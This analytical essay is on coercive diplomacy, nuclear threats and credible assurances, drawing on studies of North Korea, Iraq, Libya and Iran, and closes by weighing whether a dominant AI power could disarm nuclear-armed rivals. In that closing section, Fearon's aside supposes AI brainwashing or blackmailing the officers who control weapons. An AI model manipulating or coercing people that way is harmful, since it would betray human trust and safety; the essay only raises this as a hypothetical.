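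The evidence about Iran's aims is mixed. Before the 2026 war, American intelligence agencies judged that Iran had not restarted a weapons programme, although it had taken steps that would make a bomb easier to build. Some Iranian officials were talking openly about being ready to build one. Iran's refusal to export its uranium is weak evidence that the war changed its aims, because it had taken the same position in Geneva two days before the attack. Its officials also have reason to exaggerate their determination while bargaining.

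The argument for a bomb must be easier to make in Tehran than it was in 2015. Since then, Iran has accepted limits on its nuclear program, lost the benefits of the agreement, and been attacked twice while it had no weapon. Araghchi said in November that the official policy against nuclear weapons had not changed "for now".

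## Did threats work, and did concessions invite more of them?

Four countries are too few to show whether threats work in general. Libya gave up its programme under pressure and North Korea didn't, but either outcome might have come from something peculiar to the country or its ruler. Political scientists have counted the successes in much larger sets of threats. *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to Pauly's book on coercion, cites three such counts for the United States, with success rates of 18, 29 and 31 percent. All three are low for such a powerful country. The spread suggests that the rate depends a lot on what researchers count as a threat and as a success.

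### Do nuclear weapons help a state get its way?

Schelling used *compellence* for threats meant to make someone act or give something up, rather than to deter them from acting. People who worried about an Iraqi or Iranian bomb were often worried about compellence, since they expected either country to use a bomb to bully its neighbours.

*Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann 2013) argues that nuclear weapons are very poor tools for winning concessions, because targets know the drawbacks of using them and so doubt the threat. A bomb can destroy a disputed city, but it cannot capture the city or free a hostage. Using one to win a concession would probably bring sanctions and isolation, and might push other countries to build their own. The country making the demand has also usually been living without what it wants, so its survival rarely depends on getting it.

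Sechser and Fuhrmann present their fullest evidence in *Standoffs*, a chapter of their 2017 book, which uses 210 compellent threats from 1918 to 2001. Some threats involved several governments, so the data contain 242 pairs of challenger and target. A threat counts as a success only if the target meets every demand and the challenger uses no force. By this test, challengers with nuclear weapons succeeded 20 percent of the time and challengers without them 32 percent. When only the challenger had nuclear weapons, the rate was 16 percent. After adjusting for conventional strength, the stakes and other factors, Sechser and Fuhrmann find no statistically significant difference between nuclear and other challengers. They conclude only that nuclear weapons don't help threats succeed, not that they hurt.

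Some threats failed even though the target could have given in without giving up much. In 1968 North Korea defied American threats over the *Pueblo*, a ship it had seized with its crew. Iran did the same in 1979 over the hostages in the American embassy.

Sechser and Fuhrmann find that nuclear powers picked easier fights than other challengers, so the difficulty of their demands does not hide a benefit of the bomb. Only 51 percent of nuclear challengers' demands were about territory or who would govern, the issues on which states are least willing to give way, compared with 72 percent of other challengers' demands.

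The main weakness is that the nuclear part of the sample is small. Forty-nine of the 242 challengers had nuclear weapons, and only ten of those succeeded, so six more successes would have closed the gap. Twelve of the recorded failures come from five confrontations, because the United States, Britain and France are counted separately when they made a threat together. The study reports that the results hardly change if only the main challenger is counted. Most of the threats made by nuclear-armed challengers also weren't nuclear threats. Nobody supposed, for example, that Clinton would use a nuclear weapon on Serbia to protect Kosovo. According to H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*, the political scientist Dan Reiter noted that there have been only 19 overt nuclear threats, and compared the other cases to a traffic officer whose gun has little to do with why drivers obey her.

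### Why Kroenig finds the opposite

Matthew Kroenig, then at Georgetown University, reached a different conclusion in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), published in the same journal issue. He argues from brinkmanship theory that a state with more warheads than its opponent should suffer less in a nuclear war, so it can run a higher risk of one and should win more crises. He tests this on 20 crises between nuclear-armed states, using the International Crisis Behavior data set, which records whether each side achieved its goals. He finds that the side with more warheads was more likely to win.

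Sechser and Fuhrmann replied, in an online exchange with Kroenig, that the side with more warheads won only ten of the 20 crises, which they likened to a coin flip. The comparison is unfair to Kroenig, because eight of the other ten crises in their own table had no winner. The side with more warheads won ten of the 12 crises that did.

Their better objection concerns what counts as a victory. The data set counts the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96 as an American win. If American warships achieved anything there, they stopped China from attacking Taiwan, which would be deterrence. It also gives the United States a win over the Soviet Union in the Congo in 1964, because Belgian paratroopers in American aircraft rescued hostages while Moscow complained. Washington had made no demand of the Soviet Union. Such studies often count even the 1991 Gulf War as successful coercion, although Iraq refused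 to leave Kuwait and an army had to drive it out.

By one estimate, about 85 percent of the crises in this data set contain no coercive threat. Researchers have rarely separated deterrent threats from compellent ones. Sechser's *Militarized Compellent Threats*, which introduced the rival data set, reports a search of security articles from 1960 to 2006 that found 152 with "deterrence" or "deterrent" in the title and four with "compellence" or "compellent".

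Kroenig thinks the problem is Sechser's data. In the main published results, a show of force by the challenger is almost the only thing that predicts whether a threat succeeds. Some of the additional results even suggest that weak states make more successful threats than strong ones, which he considers absurd. One possible explanation is that weak states make demands only when they expect to win, while strong states can risk failure. Kroenig rejects this because Sechser and Fuhrmann's own checks found no such effect. But these checks can't rule it out, since no one can assign nuclear weapons to states at random.

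Higgins et al., in *Survivability Not Superiority*, reanalysed Kroenig's data and found that the advantage of a larger arsenal disappeared under other reasonable ways of coding the crises and building the statistical model. Bell and Macdonald's *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) offers a reason why both sides' findings are so fragile: different nuclear crises work in different ways. If so, an average across them will depend on which ones a researcher includes.

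A third approach is to study only cases in which a government actually made a nuclear threat to get something. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb?*, find ten such threats since 1945 and count three as plausible successes: the American threat to Japan in 1945, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and the second of two Soviet threats to China in 1969. In the published version, *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (2026), they again criticize both camps for neglecting how states enter crises. A government that expects a nuclear threat and isn't prepared to face it gives in early. Those still resisting when the threat comes are mostly the determined ones, so even a very powerful arsenal may not move them. A large nuclear advantage should matter more when the threat is a surprise, as it was for Japan.

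With only ten cases, an eleventh that succeeded would raise the rate from 30 to about 36 percent, so nobody should rely much on the figure. The evidence is good enough to say that owning a bomb does not make ordinary demands more effective. It is a much weaker guide to what a desperate regime could get with an explicit nuclear threat, because most of the nuclear challengers in Sechser's data were large powers or American allies with other ways to get what they wanted. The argument also continues in Washington over the size of the American arsenal. *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (Ruiz and Preble 2026) accuses advocates of nuclear superiority of treating weapons built for deterrence as if they could extract political concessions.

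### Why weak states defy strong ones

In his 2010 article "Goliath's Curse", Sechser explains why being strong can make a threat less effective. A weak state that gives in may face another demand later, and the stronger the challenger, the more easily it can make one. The weak state may therefore fight now to show that it is not an easy victim.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the weak state loses 4 points with each concession and would lose 15 in a war. If the chance of another demand after each concession is 50 percent, it loses 8 on average by giving in, so it should concede. If the chance is 80 percent, it loses 20 on average and should fight. The challenger could avoid war by asking for less or paying compensation, but it has to guess how worried its target is about the future, and it may guess too low.

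Sechser tests the argument on the same threats from 1918 to 2001 and uses the same strict standard of success. Pauly reports that stronger challengers got what they wanted only 36 percent of the time. Nobody can observe a government's worry about its reputation, so Sechser infers it from the pattern of resistance. This is the study's weakness, since strong states may also meet resistance because they demand more.

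Haun prefers that second explanation. He studied 116 crises between great powers and much weaker states from 1918 to 2003, and found that coercion succeeded in just over half of them. In his account, a great power expects to win a war, so it makes large demands, sometimes so large that conceding would endanger the target state, its regime or its leader. The target then resists for as long as it can. Haun thinks great powers have mostly overcome targets' fear of further demands by acting in coalitions, bringing other great powers into the negotiations, making concessions step by step, and helping the target's leaders avoid humiliation at home.

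Haun's success rate is probably higher than Sechser's partly because he still counts coercion as successful if the coercer used limited force. NATO's threats did not stop Serbia's campaign in Kosovo, so they failed by Sechser's standard. But Serbia withdrew after 78 days of bombing, without a NATO invasion, which would count as success under Haun's definition. Sechser's standard is better for judging whether threats avoid violence, and Haun's is better for comparing air strikes with invasion.

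The survival explanation can also be made to fit many refusals after the fact, because almost any leader who backs down in public might lose power as a result. It is more convincing when the demand was for the leader to give up power, as with Saddam Hussein in March 2003. In that case, fear of further demands adds little to the explanation, because a ruler who gives up power has nothing left to protect.

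### Sanctions and air strikes

All these studies count recorded threats. Borghard points out that successful deterrence is hard to see because nothing happens. This matters a lot for weapons programmes, which are easiest to stop before a government decides to start them.

Nicholas Miller's 2014 article "The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions" looks for those missing cases. In the late 1970s Congress passed laws that cut off aid to countries acquiring certain nuclear technology, and Washington began to impose such penalties regularly. Miller combines data on countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000 with a list of American sanctions over nuclear programmes. He finds that after the change, sanctions rarely stopped a programme already under way, but countries that depended on the United States for trade or protection became less likely to begin one. His case studies are Taiwan and South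 Korea, which both gave up nuclear work in the 1970s under American pressure.

In a hypothetical group of twenty governments that want a bomb, sixteen depend on the United States and decide against building one because the penalties would hurt too much. The other four go ahead, Washington imposes sanctions on them, and one gives up. The record of imposed sanctions would show one success in four tries, although the threat or use of sanctions stopped 17 of the 20.

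But nobody has a list of the twenty. If ten of the sixteen never really wanted a bomb, the threat worked on seven out of ten. The NPT was also gaining members and inspections were improving in the same decades, and Miller can adjust for these changes only imperfectly. Still, his argument is plausible, and it changes how to read the record on rogue states. North Korea, Iraq, Iran and Libya did relatively little business with the United States by the time it imposed its heaviest sanctions on them. They were the governments left after more vulnerable ones had decided against a bomb, so the poor results against them are little evidence of what sanctions did elsewhere.

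Bombing has a much shorter record. In "Attacking the Atom" (2011), Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann examine attacks on nuclear facilities, from the Allied raids on a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway during the Second World War to Israel's strike on Syria in 2007. They count an attack as effective if it delayed the target's ability to build a bomb. Some attacks did, but the effects were generally modest.

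There are few cases, and most are hard to judge. Whether a raid delayed a bomb depends on how fast the programme would have gone without it, and several of the targets were years away from a weapon. The Osirak raid also drove Saddam to expand and hide his programme, so whether it counts as a delay or an acceleration depends on when one thinks Iraq would otherwise have finished. Attackers also choose targets that they expect to destroy with tolerable consequences. Osirak and the Syrian reactor were single buildings above ground, in countries that did not go to war in response. The United States never bombed Yongbyon, which North Korean artillery near Seoul protected, so it is not in the sample of raids.

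### Does paying one challenger attract others?

Critics of the North Korean deal worried that it would invite imitators. Economists' standard model of this problem is the chain-store game, which Reinhard Selten published in 1978.

A chain has a shop in each of twenty towns. In one town after another, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If the rival stays out, the chain earns 5 in that town. If the rival enters, the chain can share the market, and each earns 2, or start a price war, and neither earns anything. A price war costs the chain 2 today, but the chain earns an extra 3 for every later rival it deters. One would expect the chain to fight the early rivals to deter the later ones.

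But Selten noticed that, by strict logic, the chain would never fight. In the last town it has no later rivals to deter, so it will share the market. The rival in the nineteenth town can work this out and knows that a price war there would deter nobody either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. Selten himself found this conclusion hard to believe and called it a paradox.

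In 1982 two pairs of economists, David Kreps (not the Kreps who studied air strikes) and Robert Wilson, and Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, solved this problem by supposing that rivals see a small chance that the chain's owner likes price wars. An ordinary owner then gains by fighting in the early towns, because each fight keeps rivals unsure which kind of owner they face. The owner stops pretending only when few towns remain. Reputation can therefore be worth fighting for, provided that many challengers are still to come and they are unsure what kind of opponent they face. Proposals to build AI systems that refuse all extortion rely partly on similar reasoning.

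The more a superpower loses by fighting, the more future challengers it must deter for fighting to be worthwhile. Suppose it loses 10 by fighting and 4 with each concession. If conceding once brings one more challenger, who also gets a concession, the superpower loses 8 in total, which is still less than 10. With two more challengers, it loses 12. So fighting is the better choice only if conceding would bring at least two further challengers and fighting would deter them.

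The second condition is easy to forget. If two more challengers would follow a concession, and fighting has only an even chance of deterring each of them, then fighting brings an expected loss of 14: 10 for the fight and 4 for the one challenger who, on average, comes anyway. Conceding to all three brings a loss of 12. With these numbers, fighting is better only if it prevents more than one and a half concessions on average.

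Daniel Treisman's "Rational Appeasement" (2004) adds that a superpower can run out of means to fight. A war may show that it is willing to fight but leave it less able to do so again. Suppose it has resources of 15, each war uses up 10, and it faces two challengers. The first wants 4. The second would take something worth 30, but only if the superpower lacked the resources for another war. If the superpower fights the first challenger, it has 5 left, the second takes the 30, and the total loss is 40. If it gives the first challenger the 4, it has 11 left, which is enough to fight, so the second doesn't challenge it. Britain did something like this around 1900, when it settled quarrels with the United States, Japan and France and was freer to concentrate on Germany.

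On these terms the North Korean deal was easy to defend in 1994. The estimated cost of a war was about 250 times what the United States spent on the deal, so a war fought to build a reputation for refusing to pay would have had to prevent about 250 similar payments, even without counting the dead. Including the price of the reactors lowers that number to about 23, but fewer than 23 other hostile governments have a reactor to trade away. This comparison favors the deal because it leaves out sanctions. Clinton could have refused to pay and relied on them instead, which might have cost much less than a war but might also have started one.

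Other governments may have concluded from the payment that Washington was weak, or that it pays countries that have both plutonium and thousands of artillery pieces near an allied capital, a combination very few governments could copy.

### Who began or expanded a programme after 1994?

If the deal encouraged imitation, there should be some imitators. These are the main candidates.

| Country | What happened after October 1994 | Did the deal inspire it? |
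|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan | Both tested bombs in May 1998 | Almost certainly not; both programmes were decades old and aimed mainly at other rivals |
| Iran | Bought more centrifuge technology in secret; approved a warhead plan around 2000 | Little sign of it; the secret work dates from 1985 and the war with Iraq |
| Libya | Revived its programme in 1995 and ordered centrifuges in 1997 | The timing fits, but Gaddafi had wanted a bomb since 1970 |
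| Syria | Began building a hidden reactor around 2001, with North Korean help | Unlikely; it never admitted that the building was a reactor |

Syria is the only one of these that may have begun a new programme. It kept its reactor secret, as Iran and Libya did their centrifuges. North Korea got its oil by alarming Washington in public, and a government hoping for a similar deal would eventually have to let the Americans know what it had. Secrecy does not entirely rule out imitation, since a government might hide its programme until it was too far along to bomb, then use it to demand concessions. Libya did offer to trade away its programmes in 1999, but it had first hinted at this two years before the North Korean deal.

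When Russia agreed in 1995 to finish a power reactor for Iran at Bushehr, it defended the sale by pointing out that Washington was arranging the same type of reactor for North Korea under the deal. Russia's use of the deal as a debating point is not evidence that the deal made anyone want a bomb. In the same years, Argentina, Brazil and Algeria joined the NPT, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan sent the last Soviet warheads on their territory to Russia.

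North Korea itself provides better evidence for the critics. It asked for $300 million to let Americans inspect the tunnels at Kumchang-ri, and in 2000 it asked for $1 billion a year to stop exporting missiles. The Americans refused both sums, though they sent food. So North Korea does seem to have learned from the payment to ask for more. But the record is mixed, because in 1999 North Korea also agreed to stop testing long-range missiles while talks continued, in return for an American promise to ease sanctions.

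The lack of imitators is weaker evidence against the deal's influence than it looks, because few governments were in a position to imitate. Suppose there were ten, and the deal raised the chance that each would start a programme within a decade from 2 percent to 7 percent. Even with an effect that serious, there would be a 48 percent chance that none of the ten started one. The absence of clear imitators is therefore roughly what one would expect if the deal had no influence, but it would not be surprising if the deal had considerable influence.

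The invasion of Iraq allows a rough check of the other half of the reputation argument, that fighting one challenger deters the rest. Few demonstrations could have been more forceful, yet only Libya disarmed, and it had been seeking a deal since before the war. Iran paused enrichment for a little over two years, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. By then the United States had well over 100,000 troops tied down in Iraq, which is the danger Treisman describes, although the artillery near Seoul protected North Korea in any case.

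## Why did compliant states still fear punishment?

The invasion of Iraq gave hostile governments a clear reason to fear defying the United States, but much less reason to think they would be safe if they complied. Asked at the time what Iran should learn from the war, a senior Bush administration official replied, "Take a number." As Pauly points out, this threat was unconditional, since the official mentioned nothing Iran could do to avoid being attacked.

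A threat can change a government's behaviour only if complying would avert the harm. Pauly calls the promise to withhold punishment an assurance, and distinguishes it from a reward. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States secretly offered to remove its missiles from Turkey, which was a reward, and pledged not to invade Cuba, which was an assurance. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of Pauly's book, agrees with the minority of scholars who think the pledge alone would have been enough. Soviet archives show that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was preparing to accept an American letter that did not offer to trade missiles.

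### The dilemma in numbers

Suppose a weapons programme is worth 20 to a weak state, and the threatened punishment would cost it 50. It faces four possible outcomes.

| | Punished | Spared |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | −70 (no programme, and the punishment as well) | −20 (no programme) |
| Defy | −50 (keeps the programme) | 0 (keeps the programme) |

A sensible target considers every outcome in the table, not only the −20 and −50 that the coercer wants it to compare. If it expects punishment with probability *q* after defying and *r* after complying, defiance costs it 50*q* on average and compliance costs 20 + 50*r*. It should therefore comply only if *q* exceeds *r* by more than 0.4.

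Suppose the target puts its chance of being punished at 0.6 if it defies (*q*) and 0.1 if it complies (*r*). It expects to lose 25 by complying and 30 by defying, so it complies. The coercer then moves an army to the border to make its threat more convincing. The target raises *q* to 0.9, but it also raises *r* to 0.6, because the army can attack a state that has complied as easily as one that has not. The target now expects to lose 50 by complying and 45 by defying, so it defies the threat even though it finds it more believable.

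Compliant states still feared punishment because of the assurance dilemma. A superpower that can bomb a country at little risk to itself can make believable threats, but the same ability means that only its own restraint protects the country after it complies. Scholars long overlooked this problem because they assumed that nobody would bother to punish a target that had already given in, since punishing also harms the coercer. That assumption is weaker for a stronger coercer, which can punish with less harm to itself.

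A harsher punishment can still work when the assurance is poor. If the punishment would cost 100 instead of 50, the target needs a gap of only 0.2 between *q* and *r*, so it would comply even after the army arrived. Pauly calls this a "concession gamble". But if the target thinks punishment is equally likely whether or not it complies, making the punishment harsher won't persuade it to comply.

Pauly separates this fear from the bargaining model's commitment problem, which concerns later demands. He means the more immediate fear that the bombs will fall even if the state complies, or that the sanctions will never end. He thinks a bargain is possible if the coercer addresses this immediate fear, even if the long-term one remains unresolved. That is roughly what happened with Libya, which got its sanctions relief and was attacked more than seven years later.

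### Why coercers punish after compliance, and what they can do about it

Some coercers are insincere. After the September 2001 attacks, Bush demanded that the Taliban hand over Osama bin Laden, and he later wrote that exposing their defiance "would firm up our justification for a military strike". Others punish to influence third parties. In 1975 Henry Kissinger argued for air strikes on Cambodia even after it had released the crew of a captured American ship, because he wanted to deter future hostage-takers. Pauly's only remedy for insincerity is to advise leaders against it.

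His other explanations apply to coercers whose threats and promises are sincere. One is that coercers often use the same punishment to pursue several demands. In the 1970s and 1980s, foreign governments wanted South Africa to join the NPT and to end apartheid, its system of white minority rule. South African leaders concluded that joining the treaty would bring no relief from sanctions, and they built six bombs. The Reagan administration tried to separate the two issues in the mid-1980s, until Congress passed sweeping anti-apartheid sanctions.

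Pauly proposes a separate punishment for each demand, so that meeting one demand ends some of the pain. American negotiators did this with Iran in 2015 by separating the nuclear sanctions from those over missiles and terrorism. But the separation may not last. In August 2023 the United States agreed to release $6 billion of frozen Iranian oil money in exchange for five detainees. Iran freed them in September, and the money went to Qatar. In October, before Iran had spent any of it, the Iranian-backed group Hamas attacked Israel, and Washington pressed Qatar to freeze the money again.

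A sincere coercer may also be unable to control its own side. In 1757 a French general, Montcalm, accepted the surrender of a British garrison at Fort William Henry, in what is now New York State, and agreed to let it retreat. His Native American allies had travelled hundreds of miles with plunder as their only pay, and some attacked the retreating column. Governments today may similarly fail to control their allies, legislatures and rival officials. In 2017, two members of Trump's cabinet wrote that they had no interest in overthrowing the North Korean government, while Trump was threatening it. A North Korean official then called the United States "a divided country".

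The remedy is to exclude, compensate or bind anyone who might wreck the deal. American and British negotiators, for example, excluded John Bolton by hiding the Libyan talks from him. Pauly argues that such steps also show sincerity, since a government looking for an excuse to attack has little reason to restrain its own hawks.

Finally, a confession may reveal so much that the coercer asks for more. Pauly recommends showing the target what the coercer already knows, as Kappes did with the recording he gave the Libyans. An earlier attempt with South Africa had mixed results. In 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert, and American diplomats confronted South Africa with the evidence. South Africa called off a trial of its test equipment that would have involved no nuclear explosion, but it also falsely promised that it was not developing a bomb.

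This remedy also works only if the coercer is right. American officials in 2002 were sure that Iraq had forbidden weapons. Telling Saddam this could not have reassured him, because he had no such weapons to surrender.

For sanctions, Pauly suggests expiry dates, powers for the president to waive them, and a separate Treasury office to lift them. Between 2009 and 2019 the Treasury added twice as many people, companies, ships and aircraft to its sanctions lists as it removed, so there is an imbalance to correct. But the dilemma applies to his proposals too, because a target may decide to wait out sanctions that expire automatically.

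### Does strength weaken assurances?

In *When Do Threats Work?*, Pauly cites a 36 percent success rate for stronger coercers as evidence that power is not enough. The figure comes from the data set in Sechser's *Militarized Compellent Threats*, and "stronger" means having a higher military budget than the target. Most of these threats were neither American nor about nuclear weapons, and most were made before the United States became the only superpower.

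A review of the major studies, which Pauly also cites, puts the average success rate of coercion at 35 percent. Comparing the earlier figure with this average suggests that stronger states succeed about as often as other states, so the figure does not show that strength is a handicap. The comparison is rough because the studies define success differently.

Coercion over nuclear programmes looks much more successful in Pauly's own count, in which 15 of 21 attempts (71 percent) produced a concession. Much of the difference comes from his looser standard, which counts partial and temporary concessions. Some of his coding is also debatable. He counts South Africa's disarmament from 1989 as a success, although he attributes it mainly to the coming end of apartheid. He records no concession from North Korea after 2003, although it shut down Yongbyon in 2007 and blew up the cooling tower.

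Pauly names Libya, Iran, Ukraine and, by some accounts, Iraq as states whose coercers later broke their assurances. Russia, for example, invaded Ukraine in 2014 and 2022 after Ukraine had given up the Soviet warheads on its territory. These cases make up three or four of the 15 concessions, or 20 to 27 percent. In the example above, a government that assumed it faced the same risk would comply only if it put the chance of punishment for defiance above 60 to 67 percent. The rate probably understates how often coercers are untrustworthy, because coercers that nobody trusts get no concessions and so are not counted.

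*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) argues that because weak states fear a strong opponent will come back with another demand, a powerful state needs more than its power to make its assurances believable. The paper proposes a reputation for restraint, earned by keeping past bargains and not pressing states that complied. This reputation is evidence that the state's aims are limited, and it gives the state something to lose by cheating.

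To test this, the researchers ran an online experiment in March 2018 with 1,028 Americans, chosen to be nationally representative. Participants read about an imaginary 2025 crisis in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers as the Senkaku Islands, and threatened to harass American forces in the region if Washington refused. The researchers randomly varied whether China or the United States was militarily superior in the area, and whether China had kept an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam or pressed for more. Participants estimated how likely China was to carry out its threat if the United States refused, and how likely it was to keep contesting the American presence if the United States agreed. They also said how firmly the United States should resist.

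On a five-point scale, Chinese superiority made the threat 0.40 points more believable and the assurance 0.18 points less believable. A record of restraint made the assurance 0.34 points more believable, had almost no effect on the threat, and made participants about 13 percent less willing to resist. This suggests that a state can reassure its opponents without looking weak.

But Chinese superiority also made participants *less* willing to resist, because it strengthened the threat more than it weakened the assurance. The experiment therefore supports the claim that power makes assurances less believable, but in this scenario power still helped coercion overall. Cebul and colleagues reply that the balance could reverse for a state whose threats everyone already believes. The arithmetic supports them, because if *q* is already close to 1, more power can hardly raise it but can still raise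 *r*. That may well describe the United States after 1991, but the experiment did not test it. The experiment also did not find that restraint mattered more when China was stronger, although their theory suggests it should.

Also, unlike Saddam or Gaddafi, the participants were citizens of a superpower advising on islands that belonged to somebody else, and nobody was threatening to overthrow them. The results are good evidence about how people reason from power and past behaviour, but weaker evidence about what a frightened dictator would do.

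### Weak threats, large demands or poor assurances?

Two older explanations compete with Pauly's. Coercion may fail because the threat is too weak, or because the coercer demands more than the target could give. Each explanation leads to different expectations about the four states.

| State | If weak threats were the problem | If large demands were the problem | If poor assurances were the problem |
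|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | It defies Washington, because Seoul is within range of its guns | It accepts a freeze but not disarmament | It keeps to a freeze while relations improve, then stops |
| Iraq | It complies as an invasion approaches | It gives up weapons, but Saddam won't give up power | It stops cooperating once it loses hope of sanctions relief |
| Libya | It disarms soon after the invasion of Iraq | It disarms once Washington stops trying to remove Gaddafi | It disarms only after personal promises from Bush and Blair |
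| Iran | It concedes most under the heaviest pressure | It makes a deal once it can keep some enrichment | It makes a deal in 2015 and refuses one after 2018 |

The first explanation is a poor fit for Iran, which held out against the renewed sanctions after 2018, and a better fit for Iraq, which readmitted inspectors in 2002 under threat of invasion.

The size of the American demand explains much about North Korea, Iraq and Iran. It explains Libya less well, because by Pauly's dating Washington stopped demanding Gaddafi's removal five years before the deal. But Washington had put off an earlier Libyan offer, so it caused some of the delay.

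Pauly's explanation is weakest on Iran's concessions in 2003, which came without any American assurance. He answers that the concessions were partial and that the threat was severe enough to justify a gamble. This answer is coherent, as the numbers above show, but it makes the theory hard to refute. Whenever a target complies despite a poor assurance, one can say the threat must have been severe enough.

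The theory is also hard to separate from the explanation based on the size of the demands. When Obama took missiles and armed groups out of the talks with Iran, he made the nuclear assurance more believable, but he also asked for less. Pauly accepts that dropping a demand for regime change helps mainly because it reduces what the target is asked to do, and that this rival explanation has some support in his cases. Where he has no evidence of what the target believed, his ratings mostly reflect what the coercer did.

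The best evidence for his view comes from Biden's talks with Iran. The United States was asking Iran to return to limits close to those it had already accepted, yet Iran held out for a guarantee against another US withdrawal. The demand had grown somewhat, because Iran by then had more advanced centrifuges to give up, but the larger demand does not explain why Iran cared so much about the guarantee.

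### Promises that have to outlast a president

Even a sincere leader who controls his own officials may be unable to promise what the next leader will do. Obama meant to keep the agreement with Iran, but its limits on enrichment ran until 2031 and he left office in 2017.

The other two bargains had the same problem. Clinton promised to arrange reactors for North Korea with a target date of 2003, but he could not legally be president past 2001. Bush gave Gaddafi his assurances in 2003, and Obama was president when the bombing began in 2011. All three bargains broke down under a president from the other party. Only in the Iranian case did a successor clearly reject the deal, since North Korea had cheated and Libya was in revolt. But the American promises had to survive changes of government that the other side mostly did not face. Saddam, Gaddafi and Khamenei each ruled for more than twenty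 years, and the Kim family has never lost power.

The main limits on Iran's nuclear program were set to last fifteen years, a period that included four US presidential elections. If each election had a 25 percent chance of producing a president who would leave the agreement, the agreement had a 32 percent chance of surviving all four. Even if the chance were 10 percent each time, the agreement would have only about a 66 percent chance of surviving.

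This problem does not depend on strength, since the government of a weak country can also change hands. Pauly treats elections as one way a coercer loses control, but his remedies are of little use here because Obama could not exclude or compensate a successor whom voters had not yet chosen. A public promise may not help much either. In a model by the political scientists Andrew Kydd and Roseanne McManus, which Cebul and colleagues discuss, assurances are believable because voters punish a leader who breaks them. But a successor who campaigned against the promise can expect his voters to reward him for breaking it.

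Even a reputation for restraint may not pass from one leader to the next. Cebul and colleagues give the example of Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, who took no land from Austria after defeating it in 1866 and then spent years reassuring his neighbours with treaties. He was less restrained with France, from which Germany took Alsace and part of Lorraine in 1871, but his diplomacy helped delay an alliance between France and Russia for about two decades. His successors undermined his work. Cebul and colleagues argue that reputations can outlast a government but attach more to individual leaders when they dominate policy. American presidents have much control over sanctions and the use of force, so Iran could not infer much about Trump from Obama's restraint.

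A treaty approved by the Senate would have been politically harder to abandon, but a president could still have withdrawn from it. In 2002 George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the Senate had approved thirty years earlier. American law can more easily commit later presidents to punishing a state than to sparing it. When Congress imposed sanctions on Russia in 2017, it required any president who wanted to ease them to give Congress at least 30 days to vote on the change. Trump could restore the sanctions on Iran without a vote in Congress.

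## Would a dominant AI power still be vulnerable to weaker actors?

The United States bargained with North Korea, Libya and Iran partly because disarming them by force looked dangerous or uncertain. A power that could disarm any opponent quickly and safely would have little need to bargain or make credible promises. How far the American record applies to AI therefore depends on whether a much larger lead would remove the vulnerability that gave weak states leverage.

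James Fearon, whose bargaining model shows why a superpower might make any concessions, argues that a dominant AI power would not be vulnerable to weaker actors. His chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues 2025), a RAND Corporation collection. He intends his argument to cover both artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people can, and *superintelligence*, which is AI that does such work far better.

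### Why a disarming strike is so hard

North Korea, Fearon's main example, has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy. Before nuclear weapons existed, a country like that would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Now its bombs make an invasion too dangerous, even though the United States has thousands more warheads. Fearon concludes that even an enormous economic boom from AI would not be enough for a country to conquer a nuclear-armed opponent. The country would also need to be able to destroy the opponent's whole arsenal by surprise or defend against it almost perfectly.

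A surprise attack would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores of bombs at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right the first time, because nobody can rehearse the attack on the real target. An AI could simulate the attack, but nobody could check the simulation's assumptions. Even if the attack would work, the leader ordering it could not be confident of that.

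Such an attack would have to be almost perfectly reliable to disarm North Korea, which SIPRI estimates has around 60 warheads. If the attacker had a 99 percent chance of destroying each warhead, and the chances were independent, there would be a 45 percent chance that at least one survived. At 99.9 percent, the chance would still be about 6 percent. Outside estimates range from 57 to 120 warheads, so an attacker that had destroyed 60 would not know whether any were left.

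The defender can make the task harder, even without advanced AI of its own. It can build decoys and keep its command computers off every outside network ("air-gapping"). A general can choose a route of attack by tossing a coin in private, which no AI can predict before the toss. A cyberattack that got through would probably disable the weapons only for a while, so the attacker would still have to bomb them or overthrow the government.

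A perfect missile shield would not be enough either, because nuclear bombs can be delivered in other ways. Fearon points out that smugglers bring huge quantities of drugs into countries that try hard to stop them, and that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack its airfields. Russia's worries about American missile defence seem to have contributed to its work on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile shield could stop. Fearon admits he has no answer if AI learns to brainwash or blackmail the officers who control the weapons, but he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among our five biggest problems.

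### The case for a decisive advantage

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects the opposite. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he argues that a lead of a year or two in superintelligence could be decisive "even against nuclear deterrents". In his scenario, better sensors would locate the quietest submarines. Millions or billions of mouse-sized drones would infiltrate enemy territory and sabotage the enemy's nuclear forces, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every missile.

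He compares the effect to the 1991 Gulf War, when the American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years and lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the part of that war most relevant to nuclear deterrence went badly. Coalition aircrews hunted Iraq's mobile missile launchers for weeks and reported destroying dozens. The US Air Force later commissioned a survey that found no indisputable proof that aircraft had destroyed any, and the Iraqis had used convincing decoys. Sensors are much better now, but the episode fits Fearon's view that a state hunting for an enemy's weapons may not know how well it is doing.

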